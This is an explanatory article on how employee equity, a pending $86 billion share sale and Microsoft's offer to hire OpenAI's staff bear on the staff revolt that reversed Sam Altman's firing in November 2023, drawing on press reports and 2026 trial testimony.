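# Employee equity, the 2023 share sale and the reversal of Sam Altman's firing at OpenAI

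## OpenAI's structure and the five days in November 2023

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. A year later it still had an unusual legal structure, where a nonprofit's board of directors controlled a for-profit business in which investors and staff held financial claims. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back, under a mostly new board.

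When the board fired Altman, staff were about to sell equity to outside investors at a price that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and his departure put the sale at risk. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), three scholars of nonprofit law, questioned the staff's motives in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, remarking that the staff's protest "may have meant more" if the protesters had no interest in cashing in. They inferred this from the staff's incentives and offered no evidence about what any employee was thinking. Judging the remark requires some knowledge of what staff owned and who, if anyone, could overrule the board.

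### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The founders defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can. Donors gave the laboratory $130.5 million, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former employees opposing a later restructuring.

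By 2019 OpenAI's leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and hiring. Donations were not enough, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell to investors or grant to staff. The idea of paying researchers as a startup would predates OpenAI. *Not for Private Gain* quotes a 2015 message in which Altman proposed a nonprofit whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

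In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" partnership controlled by the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Each investor or employee agreed in advance to a cap on their return, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

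Aprill and colleagues trace how the nonprofit kept control. It was the sole owner of a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general partner of OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business. The limited partners, here the investors and staff, have a claim on money but do not govern. OpenAI GP LLC also managed a further subsidiary, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The nonprofit did not need a majority stake in the business for this control, and it probably did not have one. Aprill and colleagues infer from a tax filing that its interest in the partnership was 50 percent or less.

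Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. A purple box at the top of the documents carried a warning that the partnership might never make a profit and that the general partner had no obligation to seek one. Microsoft's level of the structure carried a separate warning that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Staff therefore had written notice that the board could lawfully act in ways that reduced the value of their equity. But by the autumn of 2023, buyers were ready to pay at a valuation above $80 billion, and few holders probably still thought of their stake as a donation.

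OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) quotes Karen Brenner of New York University's business school, who observed that the board could in essence decide unilaterally. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat. Investors still had leverage because they could withhold future money, and Microsoft also supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's technology. Staff had no vote on the board either, but they could leave, and Brenner thought that a large enough departure would call "the whole enterprise into question".

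The capped-profit design lasted until October 2025, when a recapitalisation replaced the capped claims with ordinary stock in a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors and held 26 percent of the stock when the change took effect. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

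### What an employee owned

In 2023 OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units (PPUs) instead of ordinary shares. A PPU was a claim on a share of the for-profit company's future profits, so it would pay out only if the company made profits. It did not make its holder a part-owner, as an ordinary share does, or carry the vote that usually comes with one.

Employees earned their units gradually through vesting, which usually takes four years. Under a plain four-year schedule, someone who resigned after one year would have earned a quarter of the grant and forgone the rest. Vesting gives staff a reason to stay. It also means that two colleagues with the same grant can have very different amounts at risk on a given day, depending on when they joined.

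OpenAI's equity was a claim on distant profits and did not trade on any exchange, so employees could not easily turn even fully vested units into cash. Private companies usually address this with a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy existing equity from its holders at a set price. The money goes to the sellers, not the company, whereas in a funding round investors pay the company for new equity. Employees may wait a long time for a tender offer, and the price depends on what buyers think of the company at the time. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the tender offer pending in November 2023.

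### The rule on directors' stakes

OpenAI's founders saw that directors with money in the company might favour profit over the mission. Under the rule OpenAI published in 2019, only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI gave payouts to investors and employees as an example of such a decision.

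Four years later, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) listed the safeguards in OpenAI's structure. He wrote that the board remained "majority independent" and that independent directors held no equity, but his list omitted the restriction on voting. The board's announcement of 17 November 2023 gave the same two assurances and also left out the voting rule. Both versions concern only directors. Apart from the profit caps, neither limited how much equity the workforce as a whole could hold, and the 2019 announcement presented equity for staff as one of the purposes of the new structure.

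Just before the firing the board had six members.

| Director | Position | Equity in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None, by his own account |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | None |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | None |
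| Helen Toner | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | None |

The board's announcement named D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as independent directors and stated that independent directors held no equity (OpenAI, 2023). Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I have no equity in OpenAI" (Fortune, 2024). Toner later complained that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, but owning the fund is different from holding a stake in the company.

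The evidence on Brockman's and Sutskever's equity comes from their testimony in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and its leaders of putting profit ahead of its founding purpose. Musk lost because the jury found that he had sued too late. Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026), and Sutskever put his at about $7 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026). The reports don't give dates for the grants, but both men were co-founders who had worked at OpenAI for years, so they very likely held equity in November 2023. The company was worth far more by 2026, so these figures don't show what their equity was worth in 2023. Brockman and Sutskever also wrote the 2019 announcement that contained the rule.

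On these facts, a minority of directors (two of six) held stakes, so the board complied with the limit. The claim that most directors were independent is weaker. In 2019 five of the eight directors came from outside the company, although the charitable foundation of one of them, Reid Hoffman, was an investor. Three outsiders, Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, left during 2023, and by November the board had three employees and three outsiders. If "independent" means not employed by the company, independent directors no longer had a majority. They regained it on 17 November, when the board removed two of the employee directors.

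OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors, four of the six, to remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Because the board was evenly split between insiders and outsiders, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could not remove Altman and Brockman by themselves. They needed Sutskever, an employee who very likely had a large financial stake. OpenAI's published description does not make clear whether dismissing a chief executive counted as a conflict between investors and the mission, on which only directors without stakes could vote. If it did, the result would probably have been the same, because Altman would have been the only insider left with a vote, and the three outsiders could have outvoted him.

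### From the firing to the return, 17 to 22 November

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) took this account from Brockman's posts that night. The board announced the firing soon afterwards, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, which hindered its oversight, and that it no longer had confidence in his leadership. It gave no examples. On 29 November, Toner added that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company effectively.

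Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had learned of the firing one minute before the public did, according to an Axios report that Confino cites.

The board did not fire Brockman, contrary to some accounts. In a call shortly after Altman's, Sutskever told Brockman that he was off the board and therefore no longer its chairman. According to the announcement, he would stay on as president and report to the new chief executive. Brockman resigned later that day in a message to staff. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned.

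These first departures are hard to explain by money alone. Later evidence suggests that Brockman had one of the largest individual stakes in the company, yet he left within hours, before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job. As a co-founder he may have had little equity left to vest, in which case he gave up less by leaving than a recent recruit would have. He may also have expected to return. Still, he left before there was any collective threat to join.

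On Saturday 18 November, the pressure on the directors came mostly from outside OpenAI, with Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors wanting Altman reinstated. The press reported that the board agreed in principle to resign and let him return, then missed the deadline for a deal. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, was optimistic that Altman, Brockman and others would come back.

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. By then Murati, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, on whom the board had been relying, were all pressing for a new board, and Murati planned to rehire Altman and Brockman in different roles. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly turned down the board's offers to lead the company, and Dario Amodei, who runs the rival laboratory Anthropic, refused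 to negotiate a deal that could have merged the two firms. Late that day the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Dozens of employees announced that they were resigning.

By the morning of Monday 20 November, Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team, and Nadella had indicated that their colleagues would be welcome. In the November letter, released the same day, nearly all of OpenAI's staff said they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned and he and Brockman returned. Most signers knew by then that they had somewhere to go, while the employees who quit on Friday had left without knowing that.

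Sutskever also signed the letter and publicly apologised for his part in the firing. Even after he changed sides, the three outside directors still held a legal majority, because the board had only four members once Altman and Brockman were gone.

The deal came late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman rejoined the company, but neither regained his board seat at that point. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors. Altman also agreed to an investigation into his conduct. The law firm WilmerHale carried it out and concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

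No investor or employee had the legal power to remove the three outside directors during the five days. Two of the directors left and the third stayed under an agreement that the three had negotiated themselves.

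## What staff stood to lose: reports of the share sale

In October 2023, the month before Altman's firing, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of staff equity at a valuation of at least $80 billion. Later reports put the figure at about $86 billion. OpenAI had held a similar sale around April at roughly a third of that valuation, so an employee who had kept their units in the spring could hope to sell them for about three times as much by the end of the year.

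Thrive, a New York venture capital firm founded by Joshua Kushner, first bought into OpenAI in early 2023, according to Shontell's *The rise of Joshua Kushner* (2023), a profile in Fortune. It invested nearly $130 million at a valuation of $29 billion, when OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 million a year. By the autumn, revenue was on course for roughly $1.3 billion a year, which helps to explain why the valuation roughly tripled to $86 billion. That was still about 66 times annual revenue, and buyers at that price were counting on years of further growth.

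News outlets reported slightly different spring prices: $27 billion in The Information, about $28 billion on CNBC and $29 billion in Fortune. The difference matters little here, because the autumn price was 3.0 to 3.2 times the spring price, depending on the figure used.

The $86 billion valuation came from applying the price of one unit to every claim on the company. The Information reported after Altman's return that the buyers planned to purchase up to $1 billion of equity, and possibly more. One billion dollars was a little over 1 percent of the valuation, so nearly all of OpenAI's equity would have stayed with its existing holders. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, had committed about $100 million before the firing.

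If OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had shared $1 billion equally, each would have received about $1.3 million. The real amounts would have varied widely because some employees had far more to sell than others, and other investors could sell too. OpenAI also widened the sale to former employees, according to a headline in The Information.

On 17 November the deal was in its final stages, and a person familiar with it expected it to close as soon as December. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Shontell (2023) wrote that the offer to staff was due to end at the beginning of December and that the investors had not yet wired the money. Employees could therefore still choose whether to sell, and none had received cash from the sale. Reporters did not say whether Thrive had signed a binding contract or what would have allowed it to withdraw.

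### Who could sell

OpenAI had no plans to go public, and it was too expensive for most potential buyers. Sales like this one were therefore the only way for staff to cash out in the near future, as CNBC (2024) reported. OpenAI's rules let the company decide who could take part. The process behind the spring sale had started the previous autumn, according to The Information, so an employee who missed the December sale might have had to wait a long time for another.

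Many employees probably had nothing to sell in December. The Information counted about 400 employees at the time of the spring sale, and there were roughly 770 by November, so at least 370 people, nearly half the workforce, must have joined in between. Until April 2025, new hires at OpenAI had to wait 12 months before any of their equity vested, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). If the same wait applied in 2023, which seems likely since it was the industry standard, none of these recruits had any vested equity by early December.

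The 2023 rules may have been stricter still. In a late 2024 sale, OpenAI let people sell only if they had received their equity more than two years earlier, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024). Roughly 400 current and former employees qualified; the company then employed more than 2,000 people. A two-year rule also applied in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. It is unclear whether OpenAI had such a rule in 2023. If it did, only people who had received units by about the end of 2021 could have sold.

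This weakens the suspicion of Aprill and colleagues that the protesters wanted to cash in, which is one version of the argument that money explains the reversal. More than 700 people signed the November letter, and at most about 400 of them could have been at OpenAI in the spring. So at least 300 signers were recent recruits who probably couldn't have sold anything in December. The prospect of immediate cash may have motivated longer-serving staff, but it doesn't explain why these recruits signed.

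Recent recruits did have a stake in the price. The Information reported that, while the sale was under way, OpenAI's recruiters were trying to hire AI researchers from Google with pay packages of up to $10 million. They urged candidates to join in time to receive equity priced at the old valuation of $27 billion and then benefit from the coming increase. They also promised better access to computing power. Anyone who joined on these terms had reason to think of the higher valuation as part of their pay, even if they could not sell for a year or more.

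Employees who resigned would have found it harder to sell their equity. In at least two sales, OpenAI let current employees sell up to $10 million each and former employees only $2 million, according to CNBC. Former employees typically had to wait months longer to sell, and OpenAI excluded those who had joined competitors. Its documents also let it buy back former employees' units at "fair market value" at any time. OpenAI dropped these restrictions in June 2024, after current and former staff complained, although current employees kept priority if a sale attracted too many sellers.

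Most of these rules were probably in force in November 2023. If so, an employee who left for Microsoft would have given up all unvested units and might have struggled to sell the vested ones. It isn't clear whether OpenAI would have treated Microsoft, its largest investor, as a competitor. Microsoft's promise to match pay mattered partly because employees stood to lose so much money by leaving.

### One employee's stake

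An employee who joined in early 2023 might have received a grant of $2 million in units, priced at the $29 billion valuation and vesting over four years. The $2 million is an assumption, since OpenAI did not publish what it granted in 2023, but it is plausible for a researcher. A partner at the venture firm Menlo Ventures told Fortune in 2025 that grants to research scientists at a fairly mature startup could range from $2 million to $4 million (Fortune, 2026). Staff in other jobs probably received less. Pay has risen steeply since 2023, and OpenAI's equity awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

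If the price of a unit rises in proportion to the valuation, the grant is worth $2 million × 86/29, or about $5.9 million, at the price Thrive offered. After a year, this employee would have about $1.5 million in vested units and $4.4 million in unvested units, on the usual schedule described in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025). The true figures would be somewhat lower because OpenAI was granting new units to hundreds of recruits, which reduced each existing unit's share of the company.

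The table shows this employee's position before tax at the end of the first year, assuming the company lets them sell every vested unit.

| Outcome | Cash now | Value of units still held |
|---|---|---|
| The sale closes at $86 billion | $1.5 million | $4.4 million |
| No sale, but the valuation stays at $86 billion | None | $5.9 million |
| No sale, and the valuation falls back to $29 billion | None | $2 million |
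| OpenAI collapses | None | None |

If the sale does not happen but the units keep their value, as in the second row, the employee is as rich on paper as in the first row, but has to wait for another chance to sell and bear the risk that the price falls in the meantime. A fall back to the old valuation would cost the employee $3.9 million, more than twice the cash they could have received from the sale. If OpenAI collapsed, they would lose four times that cash.

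The employee in this example would probably have had no vested units on 17 November. The $29 billion price dates from early 2023, so someone hired at that price had worked at OpenAI for less than a year. The December sale offered such an employee no cash, and the value of their equity depended almost entirely on what the company would be worth later.

A long-serving colleague whose units were also worth $5.9 million, but had all vested, could perhaps have sold all of them, since the total was below the $10 million limit. If the sale had been cancelled, this person would have lost the chance to turn their whole holding into cash within weeks. Many people would mind that a great deal even if they expected the price to recover, because having most of one's wealth in a single company is risky.

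The sale was also much more fragile than the value of the units. It would fail if a few investors lost confidence before the deadline, while the units would hold much of their value as long as OpenAI kept its researchers and its access to Microsoft's computers, whoever was in charge. An employee who thought only about money needed a chief executive whom colleagues and investors would accept, who didn't have to be Altman, though by Monday 20 November he seemed to be the only candidate they would accept.

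### The money during the crisis

In the week before the firing, sellers were offering blocks of OpenAI equity at prices that valued the company above $100 billion, according to *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, a Bloomberg report carried by the South China Morning Post. That private market dried up on Friday, before the staff organised, leaving hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions unfinished. An asking price is weaker evidence than a completed sale, but some holders evidently thought that $86 billion was too low.

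By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* spread the story more widely. That night The Information reported in an update that the sale now appeared safe because OpenAI staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back.

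The outlook changed again when Microsoft hired the two men. Shontell wrote on Monday that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman at OpenAI, and that employees therefore had a lot to lose. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, also expected the sale to fail. Over three days, reporters' expectations for the sale had risen and fallen with Altman's chances of returning, a connection that any employee following the news that Monday could see.

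The sale would probably have fallen through even if the staff had stayed, because Altman had already gone to Microsoft and the buyers knew it. Employees who hoped to sell were likely to lose out even if they accepted the board's decision, so they risked less by joining a campaign to reverse it than they would have a week earlier. The campaign was still risky, because their units might have become worthless if the board had held firm and the staff had left as they had threatened.

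OpenAI's other investors faced much the same loss and had even less power over the board. Most of the venture firms with a stake had bought in through the spring sale, which Mathews put at $300 million. Those shares gave them little leverage, but Thrive, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global still pressed for Altman's return, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*.

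Some investors considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero. A write-down is an entry in an investor's own accounts and takes no money from the company. But it would have signaled to other investors that the equity might be worthless, making it harder for OpenAI to raise money. The Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post said the move "seemed designed to pressure the board" to resign and reinstate Altman. That is probably right, since zero was a very low estimate for holdings in a company that still had its technology and most of its staff on Monday.

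Mathews reported that several firms also explored a lawsuit against the directors and were willing to share the cost, although it was unclear what they would allege. The warnings in OpenAI's investment documents would have made their case difficult. Vinod Khosla, the co-founder of Khosla Ventures and one of the few investors to speak on the record, predicted "a multi-month legal battle" if D'Angelo did not change sides, but the offer to staff was due to end in about two weeks.

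Khosla said publicly that he had been prepared to fund a new company led by Altman and Brockman. Microsoft ended that option for the venture firms when it hired the two men, and Shontell judged the venture capitalists to be perhaps the biggest losers at that point. They could not invest in a team inside Microsoft, and they still held equity in a company whose staff might all leave.

The firing also endangered a second tender offer that OpenAI had planned for early 2024, which would have let early-stage investors sell some of their equity. Some investors, like employees, therefore had reason to want the firing reversed.

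Shontell also understood that one of the venture firms had helped draft the November letter, but she did not name the firm or explain how she knew. If she was right, the letter was partly the work of investors, and the pressure on the board from inside and outside the company was less independent than it looked. However, the claim rests on one journalist's understanding, and help with drafting would not explain why hundreds of employees signed.

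### Whether Thrive made Altman's return a condition

Thrive's position mattered most to the sale because it was leading the purchase. On Monday Bloomberg reported that the firm was going ahead on the assumption that it could lure Altman back, and that the plans could be in jeopardy if he stayed away. Its source was one unnamed person with knowledge of the matter.

Shontell's profile of Kushner, published on 2 December, gives a gentler picture. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, called Kushner within an hour of learning about the firing. Lightcap recalled that he had expected Kushner to panic and demand a full explanation, but Kushner asked how he and the company were, offered to help and did not bring up Thrive's investment. They spoke around the clock over the next five days, and Lightcap described Kushner as "a support system for me".

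Both accounts can be true. Lightcap was describing Kushner's manner, especially on a call on Friday evening, while Bloomberg was describing the firm's plans on Monday. Lightcap also had reasons to be generous, since Thrive was about to buy equity from his colleagues and he had himself pressed for a new board by that Sunday. The profile is useful evidence that Kushner did not open with a threat, but much weaker evidence of what Thrive would have done with its money if Emmett Shear had remained chief executive.

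The firm had strong reasons to hold back in that case. Its earlier investment of nearly $130 million would have been worth about $385 million at the new price, so it already had a lot to lose. Buyers in a tender offer also have a low priority for repayment if the company collapses, as Shontell noted, and their money does nothing to help it survive. Few investors would buy equity at an $86 billion valuation in a company whose staff were threatening to leave. Employees could work this out without any threat from Thrive.

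It is unclear whether Thrive told employees or directors that the purchase depended on Altman. Bloomberg's wording could describe a private warning to the board, which would have been a form of pressure, or an investor prudently waiting to see what happened.

The volume of coverage can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because many of the headlines about the sale go back to a handful of unnamed people. The South China Morning Post's article repeats Bloomberg's passage on Thrive almost word for word, and Reuters was relaying The Information. Some of the unnamed people were probably close to investors who wanted the board to give way. They may well have been telling the truth, but they also had a motive to exaggerate the danger, since talk of a doomed sale helped those investors' cause.

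These reports are fairly good evidence of the price and timetable, since several outlets agreed on them and later events confirmed them, but they are poor evidence of motive. The only would-be sellers whose expectations appeared in the press that weekend were the three former employees, who had no job at OpenAI to quit. None of the reports established how many of the letter's signatories held vested units or how much they hoped to sell.

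### From Altman's return to the close of the sale

Soon after Altman was reinstated, The Information reported that the share sale was back on track, still at an $86 billion valuation, and was expected to close in December. The publication could not learn whether Sound Ventures still planned to take part.

Some investors dropped out after the firing, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by TipRanks, a financial website. Once Altman was back, others wanted to buy enough equity to cover the missing portion. This is better evidence that the sale was in danger than the predictions made during the crisis, because these buyers actually withdrew, but it too comes from a single unnamed person. It also suggests that the sale did not depend on any one of the smaller buyers, since OpenAI could replace them at the same price with Altman in charge.

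CNBC likewise reported that Altman's return had allowed the deal to go ahead. It also reported that the venture firm Founders Fund, an existing investor, was not taking part, but gave no reason, so the firm's absence may have been unrelated to the firing.

OpenAI gave staff an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to sell, according to CNBC and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023). The deal was complete by mid-February, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). Gulf News's version of that story attributes the delay to Altman's removal. The firing delayed the sale by roughly two months but did not lower the price.

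Neither company disclosed how much equity changed hands, but later figures allow a rough estimate. The Information counted nearly $3 billion of equity sold by current and former employees since 2021. About $300 million of that came from the spring 2023 sale, and up to $1.8 billion from purchases by the Japanese investor SoftBank. That leaves about $900 million for the Thrive sale and any smaller ones, or more if SoftBank bought less than it had planned. That is consistent with the "up to $1 billion" that The Information reported in November.

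Employees who sold in February got the price that the firing had put at risk. By the time the sale closed, OpenAI had discussed raising new money at a valuation above $100 billion, so employees who kept their units had reason to hope for a higher price.

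## What Microsoft offered: the court record

An employee who resigned in November 2023 would have put most of this equity at risk. Microsoft promised to make up at least part of the loss, but that week its executives publicly named no sum and gave few terms. The best evidence of what they had in mind came out in 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit, in which Microsoft was also a defendant.

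### From a private plan to a public promise

On the day of the firing, Microsoft publicly backed OpenAI's new leadership. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) wrote that the company remained committed to "Mira and the team" and that it had a long-term agreement with full access to everything it needed from OpenAI.

In private, Nadella was soon making other plans with Altman. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, many of which became public in January 2026. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, less than a day after the firing, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". At 8:25 that evening he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith wrote that a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., was ready to go, and that Microsoft could then put money into it and "support Sam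 in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk" (OK).

Press accounts differ on how far the plan had got. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft had already established the subsidiary by Saturday morning. According to Smith's message, which is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, the lawyers had finished the papers by Saturday night but could not file them until the Washington state office opened on Monday.

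In his public announcement late on Sunday, Nadella said he looked forward to working with Emmett Shear, so he was keeping both options open. He wrote that Altman and Brockman would come "together with colleagues", but did not say how many. The signers of Monday's letter wrote that Microsoft had assured them "there are positions for all OpenAI employees at this new subsidiary". *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Microsoft had not yet commented on hiring the whole staff.

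On Tuesday 21 November, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised to match OpenAI employees' pay. In a post addressed to them, he said he had seen their petition and that, if needed, "you have a role at Microsoft that matches your compensation". The Hill quoted the post in *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*.

More than 700 people had signed the letter by Monday evening, so Scott's post cannot have persuaded them to sign. Some may have heard about matched pay privately, but the letter mentioned only positions. Some employees were probably ready to leave even before Microsoft promised them jobs. In an email to colleagues that weekend, Scott described a "whole horde" of employees who had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. He was presumably repeating what he had heard from Altman's side, which had reason to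 exaggerate.

### What the $25 billion covered

Reports of the cost range from "nearly $25 billion" to "up to $29 billion" and disagree about who produced the estimate. The American Bazaar attributed it to Microsoft, and Gulf News to one of OpenAI's co-founders. The Information gave the most specific account, in a passage that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted. It attributed the estimate to Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, who was not a co-founder. According to that passage, Lightcap wrote to Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion without Ilya Sutskever's stake, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units.

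This account is probably right, since it names the sender and the recipients and explains both figures. Lightcap sent the message the day before Scott's post, so on Monday 20 November. He was still an officer of OpenAI, well placed to know what its staff owned, and he was telling the company's largest investor what it would cost to hire them away.

The $4 billion gap between the two figures implies that Sutskever held vested units worth about that much in November 2023, and so had that much to lose when he voted to fire Altman. Siegler doubted that Microsoft would have paid someone who had helped remove Altman, which may be why Lightcap gave a figure that excluded Sutskever.

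It is less clear which units the $25 billion covered. GeekWire described it as enough to match employees' compensation and *unvested* equity. It also reported that Nadella had confirmed the rough figure in a sworn deposition. Gulf News reported that the subsidiary was meant to acquire the equity stakes of anyone who followed Altman, which would include vested units.

The arithmetic supports the broader reading. Base salaries at OpenAI typically started at $300,000, according to Wccftech, a technology site summarising a Business Insider report. For about 770 people, that comes to $231 million a year, or about 1 percent of $25 billion. The same report gave a typical equity package as $2 million over four years, the amount assumed earlier for a recruit of early 2023. If every employee had still held such a grant in full, the grants would have been worth only about $4.5 billion at the $86 billion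 valuation. Most of the rest must have belonged to founders, executives and early employees, and much of that had probably vested.

Lightcap must also have used a price close to the one Thrive was offering. At an $86 billion valuation, $25 billion is 29 percent of the company, a plausible share for the staff. At the spring valuation of $29 billion, the same sum would have been 86 percent, leaving far too little for Microsoft and the other investors.

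An equal split of $25 billion among 770 people would be about $32 million each, and few employees can have owned close to that much. In 2026, when investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, Brockman's stake of almost $30 billion was about 3.5 percent of the company. The same percentage would have been worth about $3 billion in 2023, although his share may have changed in between.

The estimate was also about 25 times the $1 billion that buyers planned to spend in the share sale. For the staff as a whole, the cash on offer in December was a small part of what they stood to lose if OpenAI collapsed.

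Nobody has produced a contract or written terms for employees showing that Microsoft agreed to pay such a sum. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Nadella acknowledged at the trial having offered up to $29 billion to bring over Altman and others, whereas the other accounts describe an estimate of what the plan would cost. Discussing a price with two people does not by itself commit an executive to paying it to 770 employees.

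### Nadella's reasons

Nadella told the jury on 11 May 2026 that he had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a new AI company or going to Google or Musk's xAI, and that he had tried to assure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He was also worried about the rest of the staff and did not want employees "to get picked off by these recruiters", according to Luciano-Adams (2026), *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*.

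In his earlier deposition, Nadella had called hiring the team "definitely not my preferred thing". The worst outcome, he said, would have been for everyone to leave and join Microsoft's competitors. His reluctance is easy to believe. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, Smith had projected a return of $92 billion on the company's investment in OpenAI, GeekWire reported from the trial. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, it would have had to pay up to $29 billion for people whose work it could already use under its agreement with OpenAI, and its investment might have lost most of its value.

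Losing the staff to a rival would have been worse for Microsoft. Nadella testified that the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for its partner. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft could keep using its existing technology but would have needed people to develop the next generation. Microsoft therefore had a good commercial reason to honour the offer, even though it hoped not to have to.

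Nadella had reason to present the offer as help for OpenAI and not as pressure on its board, because Musk had accused Microsoft of aiding a breach of charitable trust. Nadella denied demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and said he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". That aim is hard to reconcile with offering a job to everyone who resigned, which made the staff harder to control, or with Smith's promise on Saturday to support Altman in whatever way he needed.

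The commercial motives are more believable, partly because admitting them didn't help Nadella in court. He told the jury that Microsoft was responsible to its shareholders and that he had wanted to protect and fight for its investment, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, then cited Nadella's duty to maximise profit as evidence of a conflict of interest.

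Nadella's memory of his motives two and a half years later is weaker evidence than the messages he sent at the time. The selection of messages is also biased, since Musk's lawyers chose which ones to file as exhibits. The messages are still strong evidence that by Saturday Microsoft was preparing to hire the team, and Lightcap's estimate is good evidence that by Monday executives were discussing equity as well as salaries. But most employees had presumably seen none of this when they signed the letter. They had to judge the offer from Nadella's announcement, the assurance about jobs and whatever their managers told them.

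### How far the offer protected staff

Some employees did not expect Microsoft to compensate them fully. The promise to match pay was verbal and not legally binding, according to Wccftech's summary, and one employee thought it unlikely that Microsoft would pay people for the equity they lost by leaving. This employee may not have known that Nadella had a figure for that compensation. But Microsoft could have become less generous once the staff had resigned, because OpenAI's units would have been worth much less and the employees would have had no job to go back to.

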